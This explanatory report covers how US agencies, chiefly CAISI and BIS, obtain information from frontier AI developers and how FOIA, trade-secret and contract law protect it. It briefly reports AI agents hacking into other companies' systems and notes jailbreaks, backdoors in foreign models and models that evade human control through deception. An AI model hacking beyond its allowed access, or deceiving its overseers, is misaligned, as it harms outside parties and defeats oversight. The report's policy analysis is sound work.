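# How the US government gathers information from frontier AI developers, and the Commerce Department's part in it

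## What the government wants to know and which agencies ask

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They know things about their models that the US government does not, including what a model can do before its release, how its protections fail and what employees use it for internally. Some of this matters for national security, because a model that is good at writing software can also help someone break into a computer network. No federal law requires the developers to report routinely on their models, so officials learn about them by several routes, including contracts, state laws, export controls and warnings from outsiders. Much of this work falls to the Department of Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth.

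### The developers' head start

A developer has a working model well before its customers do. After the main training, employees use the model while engineers spend weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a paper from a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the best unreleased models of early 2026 about two months ahead of the best public ones. The gap has sometimes been longer. OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons step by step, in December 2024 and released it four months later. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1, the predecessor of o3, secret for ten months.

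Buck mainly asks how much an outside researcher misses by not working at such a company, and estimates that inside access is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. Buck considers that pretty small, while the institute has a similar figure and considers it a loophole in national security policy. Part of the disagreement comes from who needs the information. Buck hears a good deal from company staff, which most officials presumably do not. Two months also matter more to someone who must repair hospital computers before attackers get the same tool than to someone planning a research program. Buck expects the head start to matter more later. If AI systems speed up AI research, more will happen in two months, and a company sure of its lead will feel less pressure to release anything.

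Outsiders can learn little about models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model on the market generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while a model that only employees use generates none of these. Yet the internal version may be riskier. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch new training runs. Kwon and Casper compare AI development with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers submit trial plans to the regulator before testing starts. They also note that a regulator has to know a system exists before asking about it, but often can learn that only from the answer. The institute's example is Safe Superintelligence, a company started by an OpenAI co-founder.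 It had never released a model, and the institute says the government had no visibility into the company.

### Kinds of information and their sensitivity

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR, an independent research organization, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their work was progressing. Each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without any announcement. Government officials would want much the same material, and companies would probably want much the same conditions.

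The conditions have a reason, since almost everything that helps an official would also help a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

| Kind of information | Why an official would want it | What a rival or a hostile state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs and computing power | To know months ahead that a stronger model is coming, and from whom | A rival could time its own launch; a hostile state could pick out the data centers worth attacking |
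| Capability test results | To judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and to prepare defenses | A rival could see where it lags; a hostile state could learn which model to steal or misuse |
| Safeguard design | To judge whether the training, filters and monitoring would stop a determined user | An attacker could look for ways around each layer; a rival could copy the design |
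| Security of model weights | To judge whether a foreign service could copy the model | A thief could use the description as a map of the defenses |
| Incidents | To warn others and find out whether the same failure could recur elsewhere | An attacker could repeat the method before anyone fixes the flaw; a rival could use the story against the company |
| Internal use of unreleased models | To know what the strongest systems do, with what permissions, and how much they speed up research | A rival could gauge the company's pace; a hostile state could learn which employees have access |
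| Research methods | To forecast progress and understand why models behave as they do | A rival or a state could reproduce the advance without paying for the research |

Officials need to know how well a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They seldom need the weights themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the newest internal models are the ones worth stealing because a state that waits for a public release stays months behind, and training a comparable model may cost close to $1 billion. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, from protection against hobbyists to protection against the most capable states. Google placed its Gemini 2.5 model at the second level.

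A thief can also do damage without the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. Leaks can come from the government as well. In July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration office, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Developers have to consider that risk too when deciding what to give officials, even though trade-secret law and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) restrict what the government may pass on.

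The most sensitive information is not always the most useful. Buck ranks knowledge of how companies train models to behave and prevent misuse as the most valuable inside information, with capabilities second and technical advances in algorithms last. If that ranking is right, officials could avoid asking about many of the most commercially valuable research methods and lose little. But Buck is a safety researcher, and an official responsible for defending networks would probably put capabilities first.

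Information about safeguards is harder to handle, because a tester needs the same details as an attacker. The case for sharing is perhaps easiest to make for incidents, since the failure may affect people outside the company. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. The hacked companies had an obvious interest in the details.

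### The parts of the Commerce Department

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the department's measurement agency and does not regulate companies. Its overview page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as its work in the field. The standards are voluntary, but they matter for gathering information because comparing two companies' test scores is of little use unless both measured the same thing in the same way.

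Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and examines their models for abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. By May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for a user who got past its protections, which a test of the public product might miss. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

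CAISI also helps to build the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which CAISI developed with the company Scale AI under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. Scale's Max Fenkell stressed that the models must not have seen the questions before, because models learn tests that circulate widely. The government therefore has to keep some test questions secret from the developers.

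The center is small and cannot compel anyone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but notes that neither federal agencies nor developers are legally required to listen to it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its regular funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and describes a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office.

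A different part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can compel companies to provide information. BIS runs export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. It can also survey industry under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense. Under its survey rules, BIS may demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. A company that receives a survey must answer completely and on time, even if a private non-disclosure agreement covers the information. If it refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a court to enforce it. Willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The court order and the prison term are more serious threats to a frontier developer than the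 fine, which it could easily pay.

The rules also limit the bureau. A survey must fall within its authority under the Act and may not duplicate adequate data that BIS already has, and BIS treats the answers as confidential. It may excuse a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could matter in an industry where new firms raise large sums quickly. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986. Judging by a 2025 notice in the Federal Register, most of the questions concern matters such as employment, supply chains, finances, research and investment. A questionnaire works well for facts that a company has already recorded, such as its computing capacity, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can break into a network, because that requires running the model. BIS can compel answers, but the people who test models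 work at CAISI and need the developers' consent.

### The center's changes of name and mission

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was meant to lead the government's work on AI "safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It was also meant to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to work with universities, civil society and the British institute. About a year later, the department reported that it had staffed the institute and formed a safety consortium of roughly 280 members.

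In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center became industry's main point of contact in the government, with instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its tasks no longer included content authentication, but now included studying foreign models and guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The center stayed inside NIST, and Lutnick planned for it to work with BIS as well.

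Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the center's core function as largely unchanged, which seems right for testing. The narrower mission may still affect what the center asks about. Officials told to look at demonstrable risks have a clear reason to ask about a model's hacking skills, but less reason to ask how a company uses its unreleased models, unless that use involves one of those risks.

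The next change was almost entirely in wording. In September 2026 President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by the end of the month NIST had changed its overview page to match. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and a named NIST laboratory with "NIST staff".

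### Agencies outside Commerce

Other agencies have stronger ties to intelligence and defense, and Trump gave several of them roles in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities. The Treasury leads the effort to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House takes part through the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, and in October 2026 Trump added a Super Intelligence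 Force that reports to the president and the chief of staff. Commerce is only one of the parties that the lead agencies must consult on the testing framework, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

### Four ways of obtaining information

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer lets officials see a model because it expects something in return, perhaps goodwill or useful findings about the model's flaws. By May 2026 the five largest US developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, under contracts signed at different times and on different terms. These agreements can give officials access to material that would be hard to get otherwise, including models without their safeguards, but the developer chooses what to share and can stop sharing.

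A legal duty to report removes that choice. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A mandatory BIS survey similarly compels developers to respond. But developers have to report only what the rules specify. Kwon and Casper object that the two state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, and that neither provides for an independent check.

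The government can also learn things from a company by issuing an order under a power that exists for another purpose, because the company will want the order lifted. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Commerce eased the controls in stages over the rest of the month, citing progress on safeguards, so Anthropic had a strong reason to show officials what it had changed. It is harder to tell whether the order also made other companies more forthcoming. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House knew about the capabilities of OpenAI's next model before its release, but also that OpenAI had been working with the administration on that release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

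The fourth route is a tip from a third party, such as a customer, competitor, outside researcher or employee. It requires neither the developer's consent nor a reporting law, though SB 53 protects certain employees who come forward. The June order followed a tip. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Anthropic's partners had flagged ways of jailbreaking its models, or getting around their safeguards. Officials cannot plan for such warnings. An informant may also know only a small part of the facts or have an interest in the outcome, so someone in government has to be able to check the claim. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its evaluations had little influence on what happened next.

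## What protects a company's secrets once officials hold them

Suppose a developer sends CAISI a 40-page account of how the safeguards on its newest model work. It covers how the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, the filters that screen questions and answers, and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. The last chapter lists tricks that still get past all of these. CAISI's engineers read it, test the model and write a memo with their own results. Courts developed much of the law that would apply to the two documents in disputes over groceries, airbags and pesticides.

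### The journalist's request

FOIA lets anyone ask for a federal record, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. A journalist who learns of the document can request it from NIST without giving a reason. CAISI would probably refuse under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information the government obtained from a person (including a company) that is "privileged or confidential".

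The trade-secret half is narrower than ordinary commercial law, under which almost any secret that gives a business an advantage can qualify. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide to the case law, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has required since 1983 that the secret relate directly to making a product. In 2001 that court refused to treat facts about airbags as trade secrets because they concerned which features an airbag has and how it performs. By the same reasoning, the developer's method of training its model to refuse requests might be a trade secret, but a list of the developer's filters and their success rates probably would not be.

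Most disputes are therefore about the second half, starting with whether the information is commercial. Courts usually accept that it is. In one case, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit, had voluntarily given federal regulators reports on health and safety at power plants. The D.C. Circuit considered the reports commercial because their release could affect its member utilities' business. A developer has at least as good a claim, because the safeguards are part of something it sells. In 2023, however, the same court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences from its release are not enough.

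CAISI's memo is harder to protect than the developer's document. In 1969 a federal court in New York considered tests that the Veterans Administration had run on hearing aids. It held that the agency had not obtained the test data "from a person", because only the hearing aids had come from outside. CAISI's own measurements of a model seem similar. But in 2004 an appeals court protected notes that inspectors visiting a plant had made on the weight, color and sugar content of raisins. Courts have also protected passages in government documents that summarize a company's information or would let a reader work it out. CAISI could probably black out any part of the memo that repeats the developer's account, but would have more trouble withholding a score that its own engineers produced.

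### The meaning of "confidential"

The developer's document must also be confidential, and the Supreme Court changed the meaning of that word in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps every year. Under a 1974 test, the government could generally withhold such figures only if releasing them was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain information in future or to cause the store "substantial competitive harm". The trial judge found that release could do some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took over the case.

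The grocers won *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, consulted dictionaries from the 1960s, when Congress passed FOIA, and found that they defined "confidential" as private or secret, without requiring competitive harm. He concluded that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

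The developer has to prove the first of these conditions with specific evidence. It might show that few employees can open the document, that every page carries a warning, and that outsiders who see it sign non-disclosure agreements. Courts have rejected unsworn company statements and an agency's general impression of how an industry treats its information. Developers publish a good deal about their safeguards when they release a model, and they cannot claim that the published information is secret.

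The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, because the grocers had one. Since then, the federal trial court in Washington has treated a missing assurance as only one factor, while other decisions have assumed that the government must have given one. *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Department of Justice's guidance for agencies, says the assurance can be implied, for instance where an agency has protected similar records for years. CAISI has existed only since 2023 and has little history of this kind, so a developer would be wise to get the assurance in writing.

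A developer may also weaken its claim to confidentiality by signing an agreement with loose language about sharing. In 2021 a court considered an Agriculture Department notice that the department might pass information to other agencies and, in some cases, to the media, and read it as disclaiming confidentiality.

### Foreseeable harm

Harm still matters under a different part of the statute. Since 2016, an agency may generally withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. *Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023) explains that the Supreme Court did not consider this rule in the grocers' case because the newspaper had made its request before Congress changed the law.

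Courts disagree about how much the rule restricts Exemption 4. According to the Department of Justice, the federal trial court in Washington expects an agency to explain how release would hurt the company's business and so discourage others from submitting similar information. The appeals court in New York also looks for commercial or financial harm. A federal court in northern California requires only that release would destroy the information's privacy. Because release always does that, the rule hardly restricts the exemption under this reading.

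The last chapter of the developer's document should pass either test, since publishing a list of working tricks would damage the product. The opening pages, which describe the company's approach in general terms, might not pass. An agency also has to be specific about the harm that disclosure would cause. In a 2022 case against the Federal Communications Commission, a judge accepted that companies might become less candid if their information were released, but found the agency's account of the harm too vague for it to win at that stage.

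The New York court defined the relevant harm as harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. CAISI's lawyers would therefore have to argue that the developer might lose customers if the document were published, even though the worst result might be that a stranger used it to get help with a weapon.

### Notice to the company and its day in court

Under the Commerce Department's rules, in the 2009 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of Government Information*, a company should mark the passages it considers exempt from disclosure when it submits a document. The marks lapse after ten years unless the company asks for longer and gives a reason. When someone requests the document, the department must promptly notify the company in writing, and the company can object. Executive Order 12,600, a presidential directive, requires agencies across the government to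 have such a procedure.

If CAISI decided to release the document anyway, the developer could sue to stop it, in what is called a reverse FOIA suit. In the leading case, *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to block the release of reports on its workforce. As the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* explains, the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so a company cannot rely on FOIA to stop a release. The company also cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal law. But it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and argue that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release.

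The company has to justify secrecy, and the judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. Courts have refused to read statements companies produced later, so the company must make its full case during the notice period. If its prediction of harm and the agency's are equally plausible, the agency wins.

Companies sometimes persuade courts to block the release of their information. In 1992 a judge stopped NASA from releasing information about the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas because the agency had dismissed the company's evidence without answering it. In 1999, in another dispute, the D.C. Circuit blocked the release of the company's itemized prices, even though NASA had answered the company in detail and won at trial.

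CAISI has little reason to let things go that far, because it depends on developers' consent and other developers would notice. The greater risk for the company may be that the government defends secrecy at first and then loses interest, as the Agriculture Department did with the grocers.

### Protections outside FOIA

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose business information learned on the job to any extent "not authorized by law". It covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets. An offender loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A CAISI engineer who emailed such information to a friend at a rival company would clearly violate the act.

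The phrase "not authorized by law" is also the act's main limit, because the act does not bar a release that another law requires. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit considered the act at least as broad as Exemption 4, so an agency generally had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed it to withhold. The Department of Justice notes that, because of the Supreme Court's broader reading of "confidential", the act may no longer cover everything the exemption does. If so, an agency may now be legally free to either withhold or publish some information, and a company would have no obvious way to stop it from publishing.

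A CRADA offers firmer protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, a federal laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from a company through such an agreement. The ban has no time limit. If the developer shared its safeguard document under a CRADA, CAISI could not choose to release it, though FOIA usually leaves agencies that choice.

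The statute treats the results of the joint work differently. The laboratory's director may protect them, including from FOIA requests, for up to five years after they are developed, if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. This could cover CAISI's memo and fill the gap that the hearing-aid decision leaves, but the director does not have to do so. Congress added an exception in 2021 that, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce and Trade*, a summary of the statute, allows up to 30 years for special cases such as certain nuclear information. Five years is probably enough for most test results on AI models, because few companies will still be selling the same model by then. An attack method may stay useful for longer if later models have the same weakness.

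These rules apply only to work under a CRADA. A developer that sent the same document to CAISI for some other purpose would have to rely on Exemption 4 and any protections in its contract.

If BIS demanded the document in an industry survey, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would apply instead. The clause, available on the government's govinfo site, protects information that the president considers confidential or for which the company requests confidential treatment. The company does not have to prove that release would harm it. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. But the president can lift the protection without the company's consent by determining that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The clause also covers only information that the government obtains under section 705, so the copy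 that the developer had given CAISI voluntarily would need some other protection.

Officials could also classify the document. The order reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* allows this only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "identifiable or describable damage to the national security" and the information falls into a listed category, such as weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The last chapter might qualify if its tricks gave access to serious help with a biological weapon. FOIA exempts properly classified records, so this exemption can cover information because it endangers other people. Damage to the company's sales isn't a ground for classification, so its business secrets would qualify only if they had some bearing on security. Classification could also make it harder for the developer to fix its model, because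 engineers without a clearance might be unable to read CAISI's analysis.

### Payment for a lost secret

As a last resort, a company can turn to the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the health and environmental effects of its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' applications.

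The Court held that Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law expressly guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, and breaking it could amount to a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew the agency might publish or reuse the data and submitted it anyway in order to sell its products. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because nobody had promised secrecy then, and the Court did not accept that the Trade Secrets Act amounted to such a promise.

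Monsanto could ask for money, but could not use the Fifth Amendment to stop the disclosure. A developer would be in the same position. Its claim would depend on what CAISI had promised when it received the safeguard document, which is another reason to get the terms in writing. The developer would then have to put a price on the secret. That might be possible for a training method that a rival copied, but it is hard to see how a court would value a list of weaknesses that the company had to fix anyway.

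### Where the protections run out

All these laws deal mainly with disclosure to outsiders and less with sharing inside the government. CAISI already works with evaluators from other agencies, and none of the provisions above clearly stops it from passing them the document for official work. A secrecy clause elsewhere in the U.S. Code, in the title on war and national defense, explicitly lets the responsible secretary share information with other parts of the government, and with allies, where national security requires it and the recipients keep it confidential. Such sharing probably would not end the developer's protection under Exemption 4. The Department of Justice draws on an earlier Supreme Court decision that a statement can be confidential even when the speaker expects a few others to hear it. But with each new agency, more people have copies, and the developer may not know who they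 are.

FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so an agency could not use Exemption 4 to refuse a committee that demanded the document. The defense-title clause expressly allows disclosure to Congress and its committees, while the Trade Secrets Act and section 705(d) do not mention them. A company's lawyers could argue that those two provisions therefore bar disclosure to Congress, but a committee would be very unlikely to agree. Once members have the document, the company depends largely on their discretion. The Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings, so a senator who read part of the document aloud at a hearing would not be prosecuted.

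Legal penalties do little against foreign hackers. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who disclose information, but it probably doesn't cover an official who merely stored the document on a badly protected server. A government employee has already carelessly leaked access to xAI's models. For the last chapter of the safeguard document, the most effective precaution may be to have CAISI's staff read it on the company's premises instead of sending it to them.

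Secrets can also leak when an official later joins a rival. The Trade Secrets Act applies to anyone who discloses secrets "being an officer or employee of the United States". It does not expressly mention former officials, as a defendant would surely point out. Section 705(d) refers to "any person", which seems to include someone who has left. The CRADA law requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest standards, including for former employees who negotiate these agreements, but that rule is more about deals than secrets. The developer could also sue the former official or the rival under ordinary trade-secret law. It would have a fair chance if the official had taken a copy, but much less of one if the official merely remembered which approaches had failed and steered the new employer away from them. AI researchers often move between government and industry, and CAISI could not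 easily hire good ones if it barred them from going back.

The largest gap is the lack of limits on the government's own use of the information. Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act, the CRADA rules and section 705(d) all restrict disclosure, but none of them forbids an agency to act on what it has learned. Monsanto's case covered use as well as publication only because an earlier law had promised more protection. The developer wrote its last chapter to help CAISI test the model, but another part of the Commerce Department could treat the same chapter as grounds for an export-control order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, issued that month, promises terms on use as well as secrecy, but Wiley (2026), in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, notes that it left the details for later. Without a contract that limits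 use, a careful company lawyer would probably advise leaving out the last chapter, even though CAISI needs it most.

### Whether the public should see it

In the grocers' case, Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would still have required some showing that disclosure would cause harm. He described FOIA as a tool for examining the relationship between government and business, and objected to a rule that made it unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". His objection applies fairly well to voluntary testing. The developer can meet the first condition for confidentiality by keeping the document private, and CAISI can meet the second by promising to do the same. Both may have reasons to avoid publicity, the company because its safeguards are weak and CAISI because it wants the company to keep volunteering for tests. Only the foreseeable-harm rule then requires anyone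 to explain what damage publication would do, and courts disagree on how strict that rule is.

Gorsuch answered that Congress had wanted a balance, and that companies may need assurances about their information before they will cooperate with federal programs. That argument is strong in CAISI's case, because CAISI has no power to demand information. If a newspaper published one developer's candid document, the next developer would send something much vaguer, and officials might lose many others like it. Publication would also expose the document to attackers.

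But these arguments do not justify equal secrecy for everything in the file. A reader can learn whether officials found a filter adequate, and whether they acted if it was not, without learning how the filter works. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt ones, so the journalist might receive the document's general description with most of the rest blacked out, which would be safe but not very informative. The public has a better claim to the memo, because it contains the government's own judgment, and a short statement of whether the safeguards held would give little help to an attacker. That statement could still embarrass the company, which can decline to take part in the next round of tests.

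## The reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

Developers can decline voluntary testing, but for a little under fifteen months a presidential order directed the Commerce Department to require them to report. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and can create duties for private companies only if a law gives the president that power. Section 4.2 therefore relied on the survey power in the Defense Production Act, which covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

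### The order and the first survey

The order covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to become so. Examples of these tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards against such uses.

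The order required reports on plans as well as finished models, but nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore added a threshold based on the amount of computation in the training run, which a company knows in advance. The threshold was 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they developed no models.

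BIS began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Its existing survey rules allowed this without a new regulation. The answers were confidential under section 705(d) of the Act, and BIS's later account of the survey omits the number of companies and what they reported.

A survey of this kind reaches only companies that BIS already knows about, and its answers soon go out of date. BIS proposed to solve both problems with an ongoing requirement that companies report to it without waiting to be asked. It published the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment.

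### Who would have reported, and when

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted as well as businesses. They had to notify BIS if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same rule applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

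Notifications were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days to fix them. It had seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

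The questions had to cover four subjects, all taken from the order:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company guards them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response
- anything else about the safety and reliability of the models, or about risks to national security

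The list was a minimum, and BIS could ask about other topics. The agency wanted red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves.

Under this timetable, officials would have learned of training runs early but might have learned late what the models could do. A company that planned to start training in September would have had to report the plan by 15 April, and BIS could have had answers about its security measures by early June, three months before the run began. But if a model finished training on 16 April, the day after a notification, the company's next notification would not be due until 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the test results might not arrive until mid-August. A company that released the model about two months after training would have done so in June, and nothing in the proposal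 required it to wait for BIS to receive the results.

### The thresholds in chips and days

The cluster threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. The Federal Register notice counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excludes from chip speeds any gain from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and can double an advertised speed. It does not specify how precise the arithmetic must be, although chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones and developers can train with either. The table uses rounded speeds from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

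| Nvidia chip | Operations per second, 16-bit | Chips needed for 10^20, 16-bit | Chips needed for 10^20, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024 | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| B200, its successor | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 | 22,000 |
| Rubin, the 2026 generation | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | about 5,700 |

The Rubin row shows how much the missing detail matters. An owner of 10,000 Rubin chips would be well below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and well above it in 8-bit. BIS would have had to choose one or let companies choose.

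No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If a cluster at the threshold achieves 40% of its maximum, which is a reasonable figure for a large training run, it performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days,

to reach the threshold for a training run. At 30% utilization it would need 39 days, and at 50% about 23.

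A developer willing to train for longer could use a much smaller cluster. Over 180 days, about 16,000 H100s at the same 40% utilization also perform 10^26 operations. That cluster has only a sixth of the computing power that would have made it reportable, so BIS would have learned about it only from the developer's notice of the training run. However, the owner of a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report it even if it was used only to answer customers' questions.

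### Objections to the rule

The requirement's legal basis was open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, described the Act as a "Cold War–era law" for ensuring the nation's defense, and contrasted it with the broader worries behind the order, such as discrimination and lost jobs. The Act's definition of "national defense" covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, a few other programs and "any directly related activity", but does not obviously include a chatbot for office workers.

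BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals, so officials had to know which companies could supply them. It said officials also needed test results, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill someone, and details of security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate the model. And they had to know what hostile actors could do with the models so they could prepare defenses.

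The first steps of this argument are fairly strong, especially because the Act expressly allows the president to require reports by regulation and to study industry's capabilities. The last step is weaker, because whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen has little to do with what American factories can supply. BIS connected the two by saying that the answer might show a need for investment in the defense industry. In its public announcement, BIS put more weight on safety, resistance to cyberattacks and the risk of misuse, and a challenger could have used that to argue that the industrial study was a pretext.

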